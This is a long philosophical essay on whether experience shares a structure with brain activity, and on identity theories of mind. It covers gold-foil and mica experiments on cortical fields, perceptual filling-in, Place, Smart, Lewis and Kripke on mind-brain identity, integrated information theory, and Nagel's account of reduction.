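In 1951, Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes trained monkeys to choose between visual patterns. They then laid strips of gold foil on the surface of one monkey's visual cortex and pushed gold pins into another's. Gold conducts electricity much better than brain tissue, so it should have short-circuited the currents and distorted their pattern. Both monkeys could still tell the visual patterns apart.

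Roger Sperry used insulators as well as conductors. In earlier work on monkeys, he had made intersecting cuts about 2.4 millimetres apart through the part of the cortex that controls the arm, so that neither nerve signals nor currents could easily pass sideways, and found almost no loss of coordination. In 1955 he and his colleagues reported similar work on the visual cortex of cats. They first trained the cats to distinguish a triangle from other figures that resembled it more and more closely. The close resemblance mattered because a distorted field might still be good enough to tell a triangle from a circle. They then sliced the cortex of some cats, inserted many short pieces of tantalum wire into that of others, and in a further experiment inserted plates of mica, which doesn't conduct. According to a caption in *Cats*, a page of Sperry's illustrations, these plates were in the grey matter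 of the cortex. The cats kept most of their ability to make fine discriminations.

Köhler objected that metal in contact with living tissue polarises, which means that charge builds up at its surface and opposes further current. Gold foil might therefore have stopped working as a short circuit soon after a steady current began to flow.

This is a fair point about gold, but it doesn't apply to mica, which was used to block currents. A defender of the field hypothesis would have to say that the currents flowed around the plates and kept their overall pattern. They may have, but if the pattern survived slicing, wires and plates with so little effect on vision, it can't depend much on the fine details of how current spreads through the tissue, which Köhler had used to explain the figural after-effects. The experiments are strong evidence against his hypothesis.

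Sperry's results are compatible with the principle of isomorphism itself. Nerve fibres also enter and leave the cortex from below, and can connect distant parts of it through the white matter. The order in which neurons affect one another could therefore survive his operations and still match the order of what the cats saw.

### Does neural activity spread as a seen colour does?

The principle returned in research on perceptual filling-in, where people see a colour or texture in a place that doesn't contain it. In one form of neon colour spreading, four black discs sit at the corners of a square on white paper, and the quarter of each disc that faces the centre is pale blue. Many people see a faint blue square that covers the white paper between the discs.

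Some neurons in the visual cortex respond only to light from the white middle of that square. If neural activity must have the same spatial pattern as the percept, these neurons should respond roughly as they would to real blue. Dejan Todorović described a requirement of this sort in 1987, that the distributions of the percept and the activity have the same shape. Alternatively, neurons at the edges of the square may signal a boundary, while other neurons signal "blue" once for the whole area inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a third possibility, that the brain may have no information that the middle is a different colour, in which case there is nothing to fill in.

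Luiz Pessoa, Evan Thompson and Alva Noë reviewed the dispute in 1998. They thought Dennett had rejected filling-in too quickly, because there was good evidence that some occurs in the brain. But they rejected the claim that it must occur, which they called analytic isomorphism. A brain can represent a uniform surface without a uniform sheet of activity, just as the words "blue square" can describe a blue square without being blue or square. Requiring such a sheet assumes that something further inside the brain has to look at it.

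Their best evidence for neural filling-in was a 1995 experiment by Peter De Weerd and colleagues. When people stare to one side of a grey patch in a moving texture, the texture seems to cover the patch after a few seconds. The researchers showed such displays to monkeys and recorded from neurons that responded to the patch's location. In visual areas V2 and V3, many of these neurons gradually became more active over about the time people take to see the patch disappear. A spatial match would require this, although the reports of filling-in came from humans and the recordings from monkeys.

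The evidence on colour is less favourable to isomorphism. Rüdiger von der Heydt, Howard Friedman and Hong Zhou (2003) used a coloured disc inside a ring of another colour. If viewers keep their eyes still, the disc comes to look the same colour as the ring. In monkeys, the activity of V1 and V2 neurons that responded to the disc's surface did not change to match the ring, while the signals of neurons at its edge faded. This fits the second possibility, that the perceived colour of a surface depends on signals at its boundary.

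Brain imaging in people has given conflicting results. Yuka Sasaki and Takeo Watanabe (2004) found activity in V1 at the place where people saw neon colour. Frans Cornelissen and colleagues (2006) made a surface seem to change in brightness or colour by changing only its surroundings, and found no corresponding change in V1 or nearby areas. They attributed the activity they did find there to responses to edges, and some of these responses extended far into the surface. Responses to edges could also explain other apparent cases of filling-in.

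A spatial match may occur for textures, but the results for colour suggest that people can see a colour spread without similar activity spreading in V1 or V2. Someone who still thinks that such activity must spread somewhere can look in a later area, but should name the area before recording from it, because otherwise no result could count against the claim.

Noë and Thompson later argued that the problem is more general. A person sees a whole scene laid out before them, while a single neuron responds to a small patch and does not present anything as having a location. The mathematician Jean Petitot replied that they should have compared experience with large populations of neurons. His model starts from the fact that every place in the visual field has some quality, such as a colour. Mathematically, this is a fibration, meaning a surface with a set of possible values attached to each point.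 V1 has a similar arrangement, since each place in the visual field has a group of neurons that together respond to edges at every angle.

Vernazzani accepts that this meets the definition of an isomorphism but doubts that it explains anything, because it leaves out how the neurons work. He suggests a more modest use for it, which is to check descriptions of experience, since these are often unreliable. If two independent lines of work lead to the same structure, that is some evidence that the description was right. The strength of that evidence depends on how distinctive the structure is. A weather map with a temperature for every place also attaches a value to each point of a surface, so a match at this level of generality is weak evidence.

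### Lehar's defence of the principle

Steven Lehar offered a stronger defence of Köhler in 2003. He argued that people looking at a room experience solid objects and the empty space between them all at once, in three dimensions. He reasoned that this information must be somewhere in the brain, and that theories assigning each feature to a separate neuron don't specify where. He therefore proposed modelling the experience first and the physiology later. In his model, perceived space is a bubble in which every point is either empty or part of a surface with some colour and slant. The model compresses great distances so that even the horizon fits inside the bubble.

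Part of the argument is convincing. If experience depends on the brain, a person who can tell apart a thousand colours must have a brain capable of at least a thousand different states. But this concerns the amount of information in the brain and doesn't settle what form it takes. Eight sets of three coordinates specify the corners of a cube exactly, though nothing about the list is cube-shaped. Lehar allowed that the match could be functional, so that the brain only has to behave as if it contained such a volume. A list of coordinates might then be enough, if the brain could use it to rotate the cube or find the nearest corner as easily as people do in perception. This functional version is close to what Köhler meant by functional order. It makes the principle more plausible, but also leaves Pessoa, Thompson and Noë less to disagree with.

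### From isomorphism to identity, and back

In 1960 Köhler wrote that monism, the view that mind and brain are one, would become sensible to the extent that isomorphism proved true. Petitot also took his mathematical match to support a view like Fechner's, that experience and brain activity are two aspects of one thing. Vernazzani objects that two things can share a structure without being one thing.

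Vernazzani also considers a more charitable reading, on which Köhler is arguing from mismatches in structure. If experiences differed in structure from the brain processes that accompany them, Köhler wrote, the mental world would have properties of its own, "and this would mean dualism". That is a sound use of Leibniz's law, but Vernazzani points out that an apparent mismatch may come from the choice of model.

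This is true of many mismatches, but not all. Suppose orange looks intermediate between red and yellow, but its activation vector does not lie between theirs. The distance between vectors depends on the measure used, and a better measure might put orange in the middle. But suppose a person sees red on one occasion and yellow on another while in exactly the same total brain state. No change of measure could remove that mismatch, and it would refute the claim that each type of experience is a type of brain state.

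Antti Revonsuo defended the inference from identity to isomorphism in 2000, arguing that consciousness must be isomorphic with one specific level of organisation in the brain because the two are the same thing. Vernazzani replies that some mappings of a set into itself do not preserve its structure. The inference is still valid, because pairing each thing with itself does preserve structure, but it is nearly trivial and does not help Revonsuo find the right level.

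### Models and things

Both objections rest on Vernazzani's claim that isomorphism holds only between mathematical models, never between things in the world. An everyday case suggests otherwise. Two queues of five people stand at two counters. If we pair each person with the one in the same position in the other queue, then person A stands behind person B if and only if A's partner stands behind B's partner. This is a fact about where the ten people are standing, and it would be true even if nobody had modelled the queues mathematically.

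The claim is more convincing for experience, because its elements are not given in advance. It's obvious what the members of a queue are, but a visual experience could be divided into points, surfaces, objects or something else. A researcher has to choose a division, and then compares one description with another. This doesn't imply that the structures exist only in the descriptions.

In *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, Isaac (2019) argues that claims of isomorphism are better divided into two levels. At the theoretical level, someone claims that two things have corresponding parts and relations, and that there is a reason for this. At the formal level, someone builds mathematical models of both and proves that a particular mapping preserves a particular structure. For example, a topographic map preserves distances and gradual changes in height, while the London Underground map preserves little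 more than which stations are connected. The two proofs would be quite different, but both would support the general claim that maps represent places by sharing structure with them.

The levels can also advance separately. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex of cats in the 1950s, they knew that its wiring carried signals from the eye in an orderly way, but not which features of a scene the neurons responded to. The neurons did not respond to spots of light, but one fired when they pushed a slide too far into the projector and its edge moved across the screen. On Isaac's account, they had good reason to expect an isomorphism before they knew what its elements were.

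He warns against passing carelessly from the formal level to the theoretical one. The whole numbers and the fractions can be paired one-to-one, but this pairing doesn't preserve their order from smallest to largest, since there is always another fraction between any two. Inventing a new order for the fractions could make the pairing work, but it would not answer the original question. Max Newman first objected in 1928 that any two collections of the same size can be given the same structure. Isaac makes the same reply to this objection, that the relations have to be fixed beforehand.

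Isaac requires a reason for the match between a representation and what it represents, and such a reason is harder to find for the match between experience and brain. The lens and the optic nerve explain why activity in the cortex preserves some of the layout of a scene. Nobody has found a comparable mechanism that leads from the cortex to the experience. An isomorphism, like a perfect correlation, is consistent with both identity and dualism.

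### What an isomorphism claim must specify

A testable claim of isomorphism could, for example, relate two sets in neon colour spreading. One set could be the places in the display, each with the colour a person sees there, and the other could be groups of neurons in V2, each with its pattern of activity. Both sets need to describe the same person, or at least the same species, under the same conditions.

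The relations could be "looks more similar in colour to" for the places and "has an activation vector closer to that of" for the groups. The measure of distance between vectors has to be defined in advance. If the claim also covers spatial order, it needs a second pair of relations, such as "next to" for the places and "exchanges signals directly with" for the groups.

The mapping should come from measurements made separately from the illusion. Researchers could show small patches of real colour, identify which group of neurons responds to each place, and record its activity for each colour. They would then use the same mapping for the illusion, for the same reason that the rule in an equation must be fixed in advance.

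Finally, the claim needs a limit on how far the two sides may differ, because neurons vary from trial to trial and an exact match cannot be expected. Suppose a group of neurons fires 20 more spikes a second to real blue than to real white, and repeated measurements vary by about 2. If people see the middle of the square as about half as blue as the real patch, then about 10 more spikes a second to the middle than to white would fit, provided that activity rises evenly with how blue the patches look. A response no different from the response to white would count against this correspondence in V2. A defender who then proposed another area would be making a new claim that needs its own test.

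## Mental states as identical with brain states, from 1956

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place argued that two expressions, such as "pain" and "brain process", can differ in meaning and still apply to the same thing, and that only science can find out whether these two do. Boring had treated perfectly correlated events as one event in 1933, but most philosophers of the next twenty years thought they could dismiss such a claim without studying the brain, because "pain" does not mean "brain process". Place claimed identity only for sensations, mental images and the like. He thought believing and wanting were dispositions to behave in certain ways.

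### Identity as a discovery

Place distinguished two uses of "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition. "His table is an old packing case" is true because of what the table is made of, and someone has to look at the table to find out. He called the second use the "is" of composition. The words "table" and "packing case" have unconnected meanings, but it doesn't follow that there are two objects.

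Place meant "Consciousness is a process in the brain" as a claim of this second kind, except that it covers every case. His closest everyday parallel was a cloud, which looks like a fleecy mass from a distance but turns out to be droplets when seen from inside. Lightning is a better parallel in one respect, because people never see electric charges however closely they look at a flash, just as introspection never reveals nerve impulses.

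Composition is weaker than numerical identity. A cloud can lose some droplets and gain others and still be the same cloud, although it is now composed of a different collection of droplets. In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) made the stronger claim that a sensation is a brain process in the strict sense in which 7 is the smallest prime greater than 5.

The third early defender was Herbert Feigl, who had studied in Vienna and taught in Minnesota. In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958, reissued in 1967), he gave the example of general paresis, a disease that doctors first knew only as whatever produced a certain set of symptoms and later identified as an infection by a particular bacterium. He expected neurophysiology to identify what psychological concepts such as habit strength refer to in the same way. He thought experiences differ from the disease in that a person in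 pain does not infer the pain from anything, whereas doctors infer the disease from its symptoms. On Feigl's view, the neurophysiologist's description refers to the same event that the person feels, so that event can be known in two ways.

### The colour of an after-image

People who stare at a red patch and then look at a white wall see a green after-image. Nothing on the wall or in the brain is green. If something green must still exist, it can't be physical.

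Place used the term "phenomenological fallacy" for the mistake of supposing that someone who describes how things look is describing objects on an inner screen. People first learn to call leaves and grass green, and only later learn to say that something looks green. Someone who reports a green after-image is therefore reporting the sort of experience people normally have when they look at green light, and that experience needn't itself be green.

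On this view, to explain why a stationary light seems to move, physiologists need to show that the brain process behind the report is of the sort that normally occurs when a person watches something that really moves, and they don't have to find anything moving across an inner screen.

Smart proposed that "I see a yellowish-orange after-image" means roughly that something is going on in me which is like what goes on when I am awake, with my eyes open, and there is a well-lit orange in front of me. He called such wording topic-neutral because it doesn't specify whether the event is physical. Similarly, "someone is in the room" can be true because the doctor is there, even if the speaker has never heard of doctors. An ancient Greek peasant could therefore report a brain process without knowing that he had a brain.

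### Why correlation cannot decide

Feigl imagined a device called an autocerebroscope, which would show people their own brain activity on a screen while they attended to their feelings. A woman using it might see a certain pattern grow stronger and weaker with her anger. An identity theorist and a dualist who thinks that a law of nature pairs her anger with that brain activity would both expect this, just as they would both expect Boring's perfect correlations.

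Smart accepted that experiments can show that sensations are correlated with processes in the brain rather than in the heart or the liver. But he thought that no conceivable experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause experiences which themselves cause nothing.

Place had hoped that science could show that experiences are brain processes, not just that the two are correlated. He pointed out that the tides vary with the phases of the moon, but nobody thinks a record of the tides is a record of the moon's phases. We say that lightning is a motion of charges because such a motion produces the light that leads people to report a flash. By the same standard, experiences would be brain processes if brain processes explained everything people report about their experiences.

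This would be strong evidence against the dualist view that a non-physical experience helps produce the report. It would not count against epiphenomenalism, according to which the brain produces the report on its own.

### The argument from simplicity

Smart went further because identity is simpler. If sensations are something over and above the brain, laws must connect them with it. These laws would be unlike any others known to science, because they would link a sensation directly to an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons. Feigl called such sensations "nomological danglers", meaning that they do not fit into the network of scientific laws.

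Smart compared dualism with the nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse's theory that God created the earth about 6,000 years ago, complete with fossils. No evidence can refute Gosse's theory, but it leaves millions of facts about the fossils unexplained. Smart thought dualism likewise left its own laws unexplained.

The comparison makes identity theory look somewhat better than it is. Evolution explains why the fossils have the shapes they do, but identity theory does not obviously explain why one neural state is a pain and another a tickle. An identity theorist also needs a list of which neural state is which sensation, and it would be as long as the dualist's list of laws. Identity theory is simpler only in that identities, unlike laws, may not need explaining.

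The philosopher David Chalmers has also described a form of dualism without danglers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his basic laws would connect the simplest physical things with equally simple ingredients of experience that combine into full experiences. On this view, something like experience may exist throughout nature. Many people would find that harder to accept than a few odd laws, but it is not clearly less simple. Smart used simplicity only to break a tie, assuming that no good argument forces us to be dualists.

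### The argument from causal roles

David Lewis thought that identity theorists could do without simplicity. Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, reasoned from what experiences cause and what causes them. Applied to pain, the argument is:

1. By definition, pain is the state that typically has certain causes, such as injury, and certain effects, such as wincing and trying to get away.
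2. In human beings, a certain neural state has those causes and effects.
3. So in human beings, pain is that neural state.

Lewis used a combination bicycle lock as an illustration. Being unlocked is the state that typically results from setting the combination and that lets the lock open when someone pulls it. Inside the lock is a row of slotted discs, and setting the combination lines up their slots, which lets the lock open. In this lock, then, being unlocked is the alignment of the slots, rather than a further state that always accompanies it.

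Lewis supported step 2 by arguing that physical events have physical explanations, so far as they have explanations at all. A wince is a movement of muscles, so its cause must be physical, and neural states are the only plausible candidates. He answered epiphenomenalists with an analogy. A "power on" light may shine whenever a motor runs, but only the current drives the motor. Similarly, a non-physical state that merely accompanied the neural state would lack the effects that define pain, so it would not be pain.

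The Australian philosopher David Armstrong reached a similar view independently and defended it at length in 1968. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory*, he took the radical step of extending identity to all mental states, including beliefs. *A Materialist Fallacy of Mind* (1970) quotes his comparison with the gene. Biologists had understood a gene as whatever plays a certain role in heredity, and then found that DNA plays it.

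Step 1 is the most open to doubt, because someone could reply that they know pain by how it feels, and that what it causes is a further question. But the argument still works with the weaker premise that pain sometimes causes people to wince. If every wince also has a sufficient physical cause, a dualist must say either that winces have two sufficient causes or that the pain does nothing. The second option implies that the feeling plays no part in anyone's saying "it hurts". This argument is better than the one from simplicity because dualists have to give up something they probably believe.

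Opponents of the identity theory can still deny that physics is complete. The neurophysiologist John Eccles, for example, held that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. This claim is testable, and nobody has found neurons firing in a way that requires such a cause. The weaker premise also supports only the conclusion that each pain is some physical event, not that all pains are events of one neural type.

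### Defining mental states together

Beliefs are harder to fit into step 1 than pains. Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Materialism, Then and Now*, points out that two people who both believe that Baltimore is in Maryland may have no behaviour in common. Even if a quiz show offers them a million dollars for the right answer, one may answer wrongly because he thinks the money would corrupt him. What a belief causes depends on the person's other beliefs and desires, so a belief has no typical effect that could define it.

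Lewis's version can deal with this better than Armstrong's, because it allows mental states to appear in one another's definitions. For example, a belief that it is raining and a desire to stay dry together cause someone to take an umbrella. The neural states must then match the whole pattern of causal connections to one another, to the senses and to behaviour. Godfrey-Smith adds that the pattern has to include the strength of people's beliefs and desires.

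Lewis called a system of neural states that matches in this way a "causal isomorph" of the mental states. He inferred identity from the isomorphism, which would normally be a mistake, since two different things can share a structure. Step 1 makes the inference valid here, because if being a pain consists in having a certain place in the pattern, whatever has that place is a pain.

### Objections from differences in properties

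Several objections to the identity theory rely on Leibniz's law. One is that an after-image can be green when the brain process isn't. Smart replied that he was identifying the brain process with the experience of having the after-image, and that this experience isn't green.

The fact that people can know about their pains without knowing about their neurons also doesn't show that pains and brain states are different things, as with the professor of anatomy and the dean. A person's authority about their own pains raises a similar issue, which Smart explained by a convention that we normally take people's word for what they are experiencing while brain science is undeveloped.

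It also sounds odd to say that an experience is circular or located two centimetres behind the forehead, but this is not evidence that experiences differ from brain states. Nobody has yet had a use for talking about experiences this way, and it would once have sounded odd to give the voltage of a flash of lightning.

Smart was least confident in his answer to an objection that he credited to the philosopher Max Black. "The morning star" and "the evening star" name one planet but pick it out by two different properties, appearing in the morning and appearing in the evening. So if "pain" and a neural description pick out one event, "pain" must do so by some property, which seems to be the way pain feels. The event would then have a non-physical property, even though Smart had identified pain with a brain process to avoid positing anything non-physical.

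Smart meant his topic-neutral paraphrase to answer this objection. It describes an experience as "something going on" that is like what goes on on other occasions, without saying how they are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Chalmers's objection that if "something going on" covers any process, the paraphrase leaves out the experience, and if it covers only experiences, the paraphrase no longer shows that they could be physical. This is particularly persuasive for pain, because people in pain seem to know more than that they are in the same state, whatever it is, as when they last burned a finger.

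### Kripke's argument from necessity

Place and Smart thought that pain is a brain process but might not have been. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, that such identities, if true, could not have been false. "Water" refers to the same stuff whether we are describing how things are or how they might have been. If that stuff is H₂O, water could not have been anything else, even though chemists had to discover what it is. Kripke called a term that refers to the same thing in every possible situation a rigid designator.

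Kripke argues against identifying pain with a neural state, N, roughly as follows. "Pain" and "N" are both rigid designators, so if pain is N, neither could occur without the other. Yet it seems possible for someone to be in pain without N. We also seem able to imagine heat without moving molecules, but we are really imagining something else that produces the sensation of heat. This explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. So we have no reason to doubt that pain can occur without N, and pain isn't N.

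In his Stanford Encyclopedia article, Smart replies that being in pain may be distinct from being aware of it, so N could occur without anyone feeling it as pain. This answers only half of the argument, because Kripke also raises the case of pain without N. Many people would also deny that an unfelt pain is a pain.

Lewis's view suggests another reply. If "pain" means whatever state has the causal role of pain, it isn't rigid, because a different state could have had that role, just as a different runner could have been the winner. Pain could then have occurred without N, even though pain is in fact N. But this implies that the state someone is suffering from now could have occurred without being a pain if its causes and effects had been different, which Kripke found incredible.

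Thomas Nagel suggested a third reply in a footnote in 1974. It seems better to me than to its critics in only one relevant respect, which is that it requires no special definition of pain. People imagine a pain by calling up something like the feeling, and imagine a neural state by picturing how it would look. Since these are separate abilities, a person can use one without the other and seem to imagine pain without the neural state N, even if pain were necessarily N. The reply gives no positive reason to believe that pain is N, but it makes seeming to imagine one without the other weak evidence against the identity.

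### Whether identities need explaining

In 1983 Joseph Levine argued that identifying mental states with brain states leaves an explanatory gap. Once we know about H₂O molecules and how they move, we can see why water boils and freezes as it does. But a complete account of the brain state identified with pain wouldn't tell us why that state feels painful, or feels like anything.

The usual reply to the question of why brain state N comes with pain is that nothing can explain an identity. If pain is N, the question is why something comes with itself. Similarly, we can explain why Samuel Clemens used the name Mark Twain, but not why Clemens was Twain.

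That is correct, but it can't help to establish the identity, because it applies only if the identity is true. Someone who wrongly claimed that pain was a process in the liver could say the same. People accept that water is H₂O partly because H₂O explains what they already knew about water. N may explain the wince and the report in the same way. Levine and the identity theorists disagree about whether there is anything else about pain to explain.

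Dualists face the gap too, since they have to accept a basic law that connects N with pain. Identity has a slight advantage, because a law connecting two things could have been different, and we can reasonably ask why it wasn't.

### Davidson's token identity

Donald Davidson defended a weaker claim in 1970. He started from three assumptions: that mental events cause physical ones, that any cause and effect fall under a strict law, and that no strict laws mention beliefs or desires. If a woman's decision to wave causes her arm to rise, some strict law must cover the two events, and that law can't describe the first as a decision. So the decision must also have a physical description, which makes it a physical event.

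Davidson made the third assumption because he thought we work out what people believe by making sense of them as a whole. A surprising remark may lead us to change our minds about what the speaker wants, believes or means by her words. Nothing in neurophysiology corresponds to that standard of making sense, so Davidson thought that no strict law could connect the mental and physical vocabularies.

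Token identity avoids the problem that one kind of mental state may occur in physically different systems, but it provides no general rule for inferring mental states from neural ones. Knowing that yesterday's decision was a certain neural event does not let us predict which neural event tomorrow's decision will be. The evidence is also indirect. Researchers can test a type identity by looking for exceptions, but a single event happens only once, so the case for a token identity depends entirely on the general argument for token identity.

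Critics have also argued that, on Davidson's view, a decision causes a movement because of its neural properties, and that its being a decision seems to make no difference. Davidson denied this, but the objection is awkward for a theory that starts from the premise that mental events cause physical ones.

Types can also be broader or narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of hedges cut into the shape of peacocks, which share that shape although no two have the same arrangement of twigs. Similarly, a man's toothaches may be neural events of one type, his cat's of a somewhat similar type, and an alien's of a very different type. Someone can therefore deny that pain is the same type of neural event in all creatures without giving up types altogether.

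### Integrated information theory

The most developed identity claim in current neuroscience comes from integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. Larissa Albantakis, Tononi and colleagues set out version 4.0 in 2023. They start with features they think every experience has: it exists for its subject, is specific, is a single whole with definite limits, and has parts related to one another. They then ask what a physical system must be like to have corresponding features.

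For each group of units in the system, the theory measures how much the group's current state narrows down the system's possible states a moment earlier and a moment later. These results and their overlaps make up the system's cause-effect structure. The theory identifies an experience with this structure, not with the units or their firing.

The units must also form a whole to belong to a single experience. If two units each copy the other's last state, cutting the connection in either direction changes what the pair can do, so the pair is integrated. If only the first unit affects the second, there is no return connection to cut, and the pair's integrated information is zero. The same is true of any network in which signals travel only forwards.

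According to the theory, there could be an experience even when none of the neurons in a region is firing, but all of them could fire. If a drug then made them unable to fire, the experience would disappear. The activation vector is all zeros in both cases, and only the neurons' ability to fire has changed.

Andrew Haun and Tononi (2019) tried to show that a cause-effect structure can match an experience. They calculated that a small grid of connected units has a structure whose parts overlap and include one another, as regions of visual space do. If the experience is the structure, the two should match. But Köhler also expected a match, and the two could match even if they were different things.

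The identity cannot yet be tested directly, because the calculation has to consider every group of neurons, and even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* form more than $10^{90}$ groups. Researchers instead test predictions about the brain that proponents of integrated information theory derive from it with further assumptions. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, reported on 256 people who looked at images for different lengths of time. Activity in the back of the cortex lasted as long as the image, as the proponents had predicted, but the sustained synchronisation they had predicted within that region did not appear. This is evidence against their account of which brain activity goes with seeing. The results provide little evidence about identity, since a dualist could have made both predictions.

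### Networks that behave alike but are built differently

In an artificial network with loops, later activity depends on earlier activity. For any fixed number of time steps, an engineer can build a second network without loops that gives the same output for every input. The second network has a separate copy of the units for each step, and each copy passes signals only to the next.

According to integrated information theory, a physical circuit with the loops could have an experience, but the circuit without them could not. If both networks are programs on ordinary computers, the theory applies to the chips, not the programs. Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues (2024) analysed a simple computer that exactly simulated a small network, and found that it lacked the network's cause-effect structure. On this theory, a program that behaved just like a person, or even simulated every neuron in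 a brain, would not thereby have a person's experiences.

If pain is instead a type of activity in living nerve cells, neither network can feel pain, whatever its chips are like. An identity theorist could identify pain with a more abstract type of activity, such as a certain rhythm, which artificial units might share. Whether the two networks had the same experiences would then depend on whether both had that rhythm.

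On Lewis's argument, a network would be in pain if one of its states had the causes and effects that define pain, even if that state were quite unlike N. Similar behaviour would not be enough, because a machine that looked up every response in an enormous table might behave like someone in pain without having any internal state with the right connections to its other states.

Adrien Doerig and colleagues (2019) used such pairs of networks to criticise integrated information theory. Since the two networks give the same outputs, they would also give the same reports. Scientists rely on reports to study experience, so they could not use them to confirm the difference the theory claims between the networks. In 2025 a large group of researchers argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that the theory's central claims are untestable and therefore unscientific. Tononi and colleagues replied that a theory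 should first be tested on people, whose experiences are not in doubt, and then extended to other systems.

That order is reasonable, but the difficulty lies in the extension. In people, pain occurs with living cells, loops and a certain causal role. A test on people can show that all three accompany pain, but not which one is pain. Artificial networks can have some of these features without the others, but a network's reports are evidence of experience only if one has already decided which feature matters.

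### What an identity claim must show

Suppose someone claims that toothache is a certain pattern of firing in a certain part of the cortex. They have to specify whether they mean all toothaches or a single one, and what counts as the same pattern in another person. If they mean all toothaches, one clear case of toothache without the pattern, or of the pattern without toothache, would refute the claim.

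If experimenters find no such case, the defender still needs a reason to think that the toothache and the firing are one thing rather than two. The best available reason is that toothache makes people hold their jaws and call the dentist, and the firing already accounts for these effects. A dualist should then have to say what a separate toothache contributes.

A defender of the identity theory must also say why toothache is a particular pattern of firing and not something else that always occurs with it, such as the causal role the firing plays. Surgeons might one day replace the cells, one at a time, with electronic parts that respond to signals in the same way. The firing of living cells would stop, but the causal role would stay the same. The patient would still complain of toothache, but this would not show whether the toothache remained, because the parts were designed to keep all such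 behaviour unchanged.

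## Reducing psychology to neuroscience, from 1961

Reducing psychology to neuroscience means showing that psychological laws follow from neuroscientific theory. For example, people remember a lesson longer if they spread their study over several days. Reducing this law would mean showing that it follows from a theory of how connections between neurons grow stronger.

The standard account of reduction comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who set two formal conditions in *The Structure of Science* (1961). First, bridge laws must connect any terms of the reduced theory that the more basic theory lacks with terms that it has, since a valid argument can't introduce a new term in its conclusion, apart from some trivial exceptions. Second, the laws of the reduced theory must follow from the basic theory and the bridge laws together.

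### Deriving the gas law

Nagel's main example is the ideal gas law, $pV = kT$, where $p$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $T$ the absolute temperature and $k$ a constant for a given amount of gas. The basic theory treats the gas as a huge number of tiny elastic balls that obey Newton's laws. Its terms include mass and speed but not temperature.

Suppose a molecule of mass $m$ moves towards one wall of a cubic box with sides of length $L$, at speed $v_x$. When it bounces off, it gives the wall a momentum of $2mv_x$, and it returns after $2L/v_x$ seconds. The average force on the wall is therefore $mv_x^2/L$. Dividing by the wall's area, $L^2$, gives a pressure of $mv_x^2/V$. For $N$ molecules, the total is $N$ times the average of this. Since the molecules move equally in all three directions, the average of $v_x^2$ is a third of the average of $v^2$, the square of the full speed. So

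$$pV=\tfrac{1}{3}Nm\overline{v^2}=\tfrac{2}{3}E$$

where $E$ is the total kinetic energy of the molecules, or $N$ times their mean kinetic energy.

Everything up to this point is mechanics, and $T$ hasn't appeared. To reach the gas law we have to add

$$\tfrac{2}{3}E=kT$$

This is the bridge law. Substituting it into the previous equation gives $pV = kT$.

Nagel points out that nobody could find the bridge law by analysing the word "temperature", because people can understand that a glass of milk is at 10 degrees without having heard of molecules. If thermometers were the only way to find out the molecules' energy, the bridge law would be a convention for measuring that energy. But physicists can also calculate the energy from other measurements, such as the viscosity of the gas, so they can test whether it is proportional to temperature.

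Nagel adds that deriving one known law would be a small achievement, because someone could have chosen the bridge law just to get that result. But if the molecules take up some space and attract one another, the molecular theory also yields van der Waals's law, which describes real gases better than the law he started from. The theory also contains the number of molecules in a litre of gas under standard conditions, and physicists get matching values for this number from the jiggling of small particles in a liquid and from the structure of crystals.

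### What different bridge laws earn

Suppose psychologists had a law that hungry animals pay more attention to food, and neuroscientists had a law that neural state $N_1$ leads to neural state $N_2$. The derivation would have three steps:

1. If an animal is hungry, it is in $N_1$.
2. If it is in $N_1$, it goes into $N_2$.
3. If it is in $N_2$, it pays more attention to food.

The first bridge law goes from the mental state to the neural one, and the second goes from neural back to mental. If researchers know only that $N_1$ is sufficient for hunger, they have the converse of the first bridge law. They can then explain why animals in $N_1$ pay more attention to food, but not why hungry animals in general do.

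A law that hunger and $N_1$ always occur together is enough for the derivation. But Fodor (1974) points out in *Special Sciences* that hunger could still be a non-physical event. The reduction would then explain why hunger leads to attention, but not why hunger occurs with $N_1$. Hilary Putnam argued in a 1967 paper, now known as *The Nature of Mental States*, that if the two were identical there would be no correlation to explain. The derivation is the same whether they are identical or only correlated by law.

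### Reducing a thing and denying it

Nagel argued that if scientists discovered the full physical conditions for a headache, they would have explained headaches, and people would still have them. Deriving the gas law likewise doesn't stop a gas from being hot. Nagel was replying to people who resist reduction because they think it would show that headaches are not real.

Chemists denied the existence of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* contrasts this with visible light, which physicists kept and identified with radiation of certain wavelengths. The difference is how much of the old theory survives. Burning wood takes up oxygen and releases no phlogiston, so the old account was wrong even about the direction of the process. Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that beliefs and desires may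 also turn out not to exist, because the brain seems to work with patterns of activity that don't resemble sentences. The psychology of belief would then fail to reduce to neuroscience, but showing this would require evidence that this psychology is badly wrong about what people do.

### Hungry octopuses and the price of money

In the same paper Putnam argued that the identity theory is too ambitious. If hunger is a certain physical-chemical state of the brain, then everything that can be hungry must be capable of that state. An octopus can be hungry, but about two-thirds of its neurons are in its arms, and its lineage split from ours more than 500 million years ago. *Putnam on identity theory*, a set of course notes, states that one psychological state with different physical correlates in a mammal and an octopus would be enough to refute the theory. Putnam allowed that evolution might always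 arrive at the same brain state for hunger, as it arrived at similar eyes in mammals and octopuses, but he thought this unlikely.

Philosophers call this possibility multiple realization, because one kind of mental state can occur in physically different kinds of system. Fodor extended the argument to every science above physics. His example was Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. If the law is true, it applies to exchanges in shell beads, banknotes and signed cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but the only physical description that covers them all is a long list, which would have to include forms of money nobody has invented yet. Fodor thought psychology is probably like economics in this respect, and that computers make this even more likely. He didn't claim to have proved it, since the question is empirical.

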